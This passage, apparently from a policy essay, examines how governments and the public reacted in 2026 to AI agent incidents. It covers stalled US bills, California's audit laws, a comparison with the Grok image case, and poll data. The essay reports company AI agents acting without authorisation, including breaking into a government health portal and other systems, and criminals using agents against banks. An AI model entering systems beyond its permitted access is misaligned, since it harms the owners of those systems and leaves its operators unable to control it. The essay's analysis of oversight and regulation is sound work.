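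The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could help with misdirection, because somebody would ask early whether an agent was involved. But a caucus is only a group of legislators, so it can't demand a company's records or order anyone to do anything.

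Lieu joined the House Democratic leadership, which may help his bill in the new Congress. But Trump will still be president, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry down.

### What had become law by December

None of the federal bills in the table had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, and Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican partner. An Associated Press report published by WPXI found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. Legislators had not even agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules.

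California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws in early September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law includes a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the agent incidents can at most have helped them pass.

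The table compares this response with the one to Grok, using the four measures from the beginning.

| Measure | Grok | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first official act with practical effect | About two weeks, to Indonesia's block | About ten weeks, to California's subpoena |
| Scope | AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Mostly inquiries into particular companies, plus a general accord |
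| Binding force | A ban with large fines in the EU | A voluntary accord; investigators can demand evidence |
| Survival | The Asian blocks ended within weeks, and the EU ban has only just begun | Too early to tell |

The American government also responded more slowly to the agent incidents than to the Colonial Pipeline attack, after which it issued a binding order in 20 days. By 1 December, 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, it had issued no such order for AI developers. But the Transportation Security Administration already had authority over pipelines, and the petrol queues gave it an obvious reason to act. No federal agency had equivalent authority over AI developers, and most Americans noticed no effect on their lives. These differences can explain the slow response without assuming that people had got used to AI crime.

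### Did the reaction fade as the cases piled up?

If people were getting used to runaway agents, the later disclosures should have drawn less coverage and less official action than the first ones. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage, so this part of the test depends on impressions. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, described isolated stories turning into a flood by late September. The Indian Express noted that month that OpenAI had disclosed six further cases at once. Each of those six probably got less attention than the Hugging Face incident, but the subject as a whole got more.

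Official action is easier to compare, and it looks much more like sensitisation than habituation. In the week after the July disclosure, the main official response was one bill. The last week of September brought Albanese's announcement, OpenAI's wider pause, the White House accord, the Senate hearing and Hawley's plan for the AI Agent Accountability Act. In October, *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that governments around the world were hardening their positions.

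The reaction to the Claude espionage campaign of 2025 suggests the same thing. Senator Chris Murphy called it a "national security crisis" and demanded regulation (CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*), but little followed except a hearing. Less than a year later, Murphy was sponsoring a specific bill with a Republican. He had evidently not lost interest after the first incident, although the two situations aren't quite comparable, because foreign spies were to blame in 2025 and the companies' own agents were to blame in 2026.

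An important weakness of this test is that the series lasted less than five months, whereas people took years to stop remarking on unusual weather. OpenAI's new disclosure system should make patterns easier to spot, but it could also start habituation by turning each break-in into an entry on a list that nobody outside the industry reads. If a case like the Medicare intrusion no longer gets a statement from a prime minister in 2027, that would suggest habituation has begun.

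### Fierce, paralysed or inflated?

Kapoor and Narayanan called the public reaction fierce for such small harms. They see the incidents as support for their view that AI dangers will usually become visible before they become catastrophic, because today's agents misbehave while they are still bad at hiding it. They also credit AI safety researchers with keeping up the pressure on companies. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people are responding to what the incidents may signal about the future, as Slovic found people do after accidents involving unfamiliar technologies.

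The polls fit this fairly well and suggest that people have not stopped caring. In September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a government priority.

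The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, took nearly the opposite view of the government. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he called it paralysed and complained that the Trump administration had not opened an investigation, issued a statement or recalled a product. He was apparently wrong about the investigation, which the FTC had already begun but not yet confirmed. He was right that the administration had imposed nothing on the companies, and the accord it arranged three days later didn't change that. Marcus also asked how Americans would react if a Chinese AI had done the same things. They would almost certainly have reacted more strongly, which suggests that the mild official response had more to do with who was responsible than with how often such incidents had happened.

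Other commentators think the press and politicians exaggerated the incidents. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, and Wikimedia said the agents had not altered any publicly visible content. The only person in physical danger in that week's AI news was a teenage hiker near Vancouver who had followed a descent route that Claude made up, and that case did not involve a rogue agent. Journalists also have no reason to report the millions of tasks that agents complete without trouble. The sceptics add that AI companies benefit from talk of dangerously powerful products, and that rules written with the companies' help may favour them over smaller rivals.

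The sceptics have a fair point about harm, but small harms can still be good evidence of a larger danger. Their case would be stronger if the agents had done only what their operators asked. When an agent enters a government's health portal without permission, it is clear that the company doesn't fully control it, whether or not the files were important.

These three views could all be right because they address different questions. Marcus judged what the administration did, Kapoor and Narayanan judged how society reacted, and the sceptics judged whether the harm warranted that reaction. A loud reaction to small harms can produce very little law, so public alarm in 2026 is weak evidence of how firmly a government would act after a major incident.

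### What else changed in 2026

Several other things that happened at the same time could each explain why the reaction grew. Most obviously, the disclosures got more serious. Most people find a break-in at a national health service more alarming than one at a software company, so people who were slowly becoming numb could still have reacted more strongly in September than in July.

Politicians talked more about AI because of the elections, but Congress also went into recess for them. The exit poll is hard to interpret because it asked about AI and data centres together. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but people often oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise. Some who voted for the restrictions may never have heard of the Hugging Face incident.

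Opinion was also turning against AI before anybody knew about the agents. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. Semafor reported on another survey, in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good overall, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Worries about jobs probably explain a good part of this.

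The same survey contains a small piece of evidence for habituation. Gallup (2026), which ran it with Bentley University, points out that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before they got worse. They improved even though AI fraud was becoming common. People may have got used to the fraud, or they may have found AI more useful.

The companies' own behaviour is the confound with no real parallel in the historical cases. They responded to bad news by asking the government to slow them down, which the tobacco, chemical and gun industries did not do. When the people who build a technology say it is dangerous, the public is likely to be alarmed however many earlier incidents it has tolerated. After the imagined power cut, a company facing lawsuits over hundreds of deaths might be much less forthcoming.

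### Has there been a major AI incident yet?

The agent break-ins don't meet the definition of a major AI incident. They were sudden, and AI clearly played the main part, but the damage was neither severe nor visible to most people.

Some reports from the autumn of 2026 describe more serious attacks. In October, South Korea's president spoke of considerable public concern after hackers used an AI system against the country's banks. The security company Straiker said that criminals had used agents running on Claude, Grok and Kimi, a Chinese model, to target more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America and steal customers' details. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, this figure counts targets rather than successful break-ins, and nobody has independently confirmed that all of them were targeted. In November, two American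 senators listed "rogue AI disrupting banking services" among recent events, while industry insiders told reporters that no bank had been affected by incidents like the one at Hugging Face. These cases can't count as major incidents until somebody establishes what happened.

The Grok case comes closest to a major AI incident. Its images appeared within days, anyone could see them, and an AI system made all of them. The harm to the people shown was real and sometimes severe, especially for children. The main doubt is whether 3 million separate abuses by many thousands of users count as one event. California's single-incident test raises the same problem for 30,000 small frauds, although in Grok's case one company had released one feature and could turn it off.

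If the Grok incident counts as a major AI incident, it is the only one so far. Governments had tolerated smaller harms of the same kind for more than six years before it, yet it drew a faster and broader response than any of them. This is a single case, involving a famous company and a harm that everybody could recognise on sight. In the imagined blackout, investigators would have to establish that an AI agent was responsible before anyone could respond in the same way.
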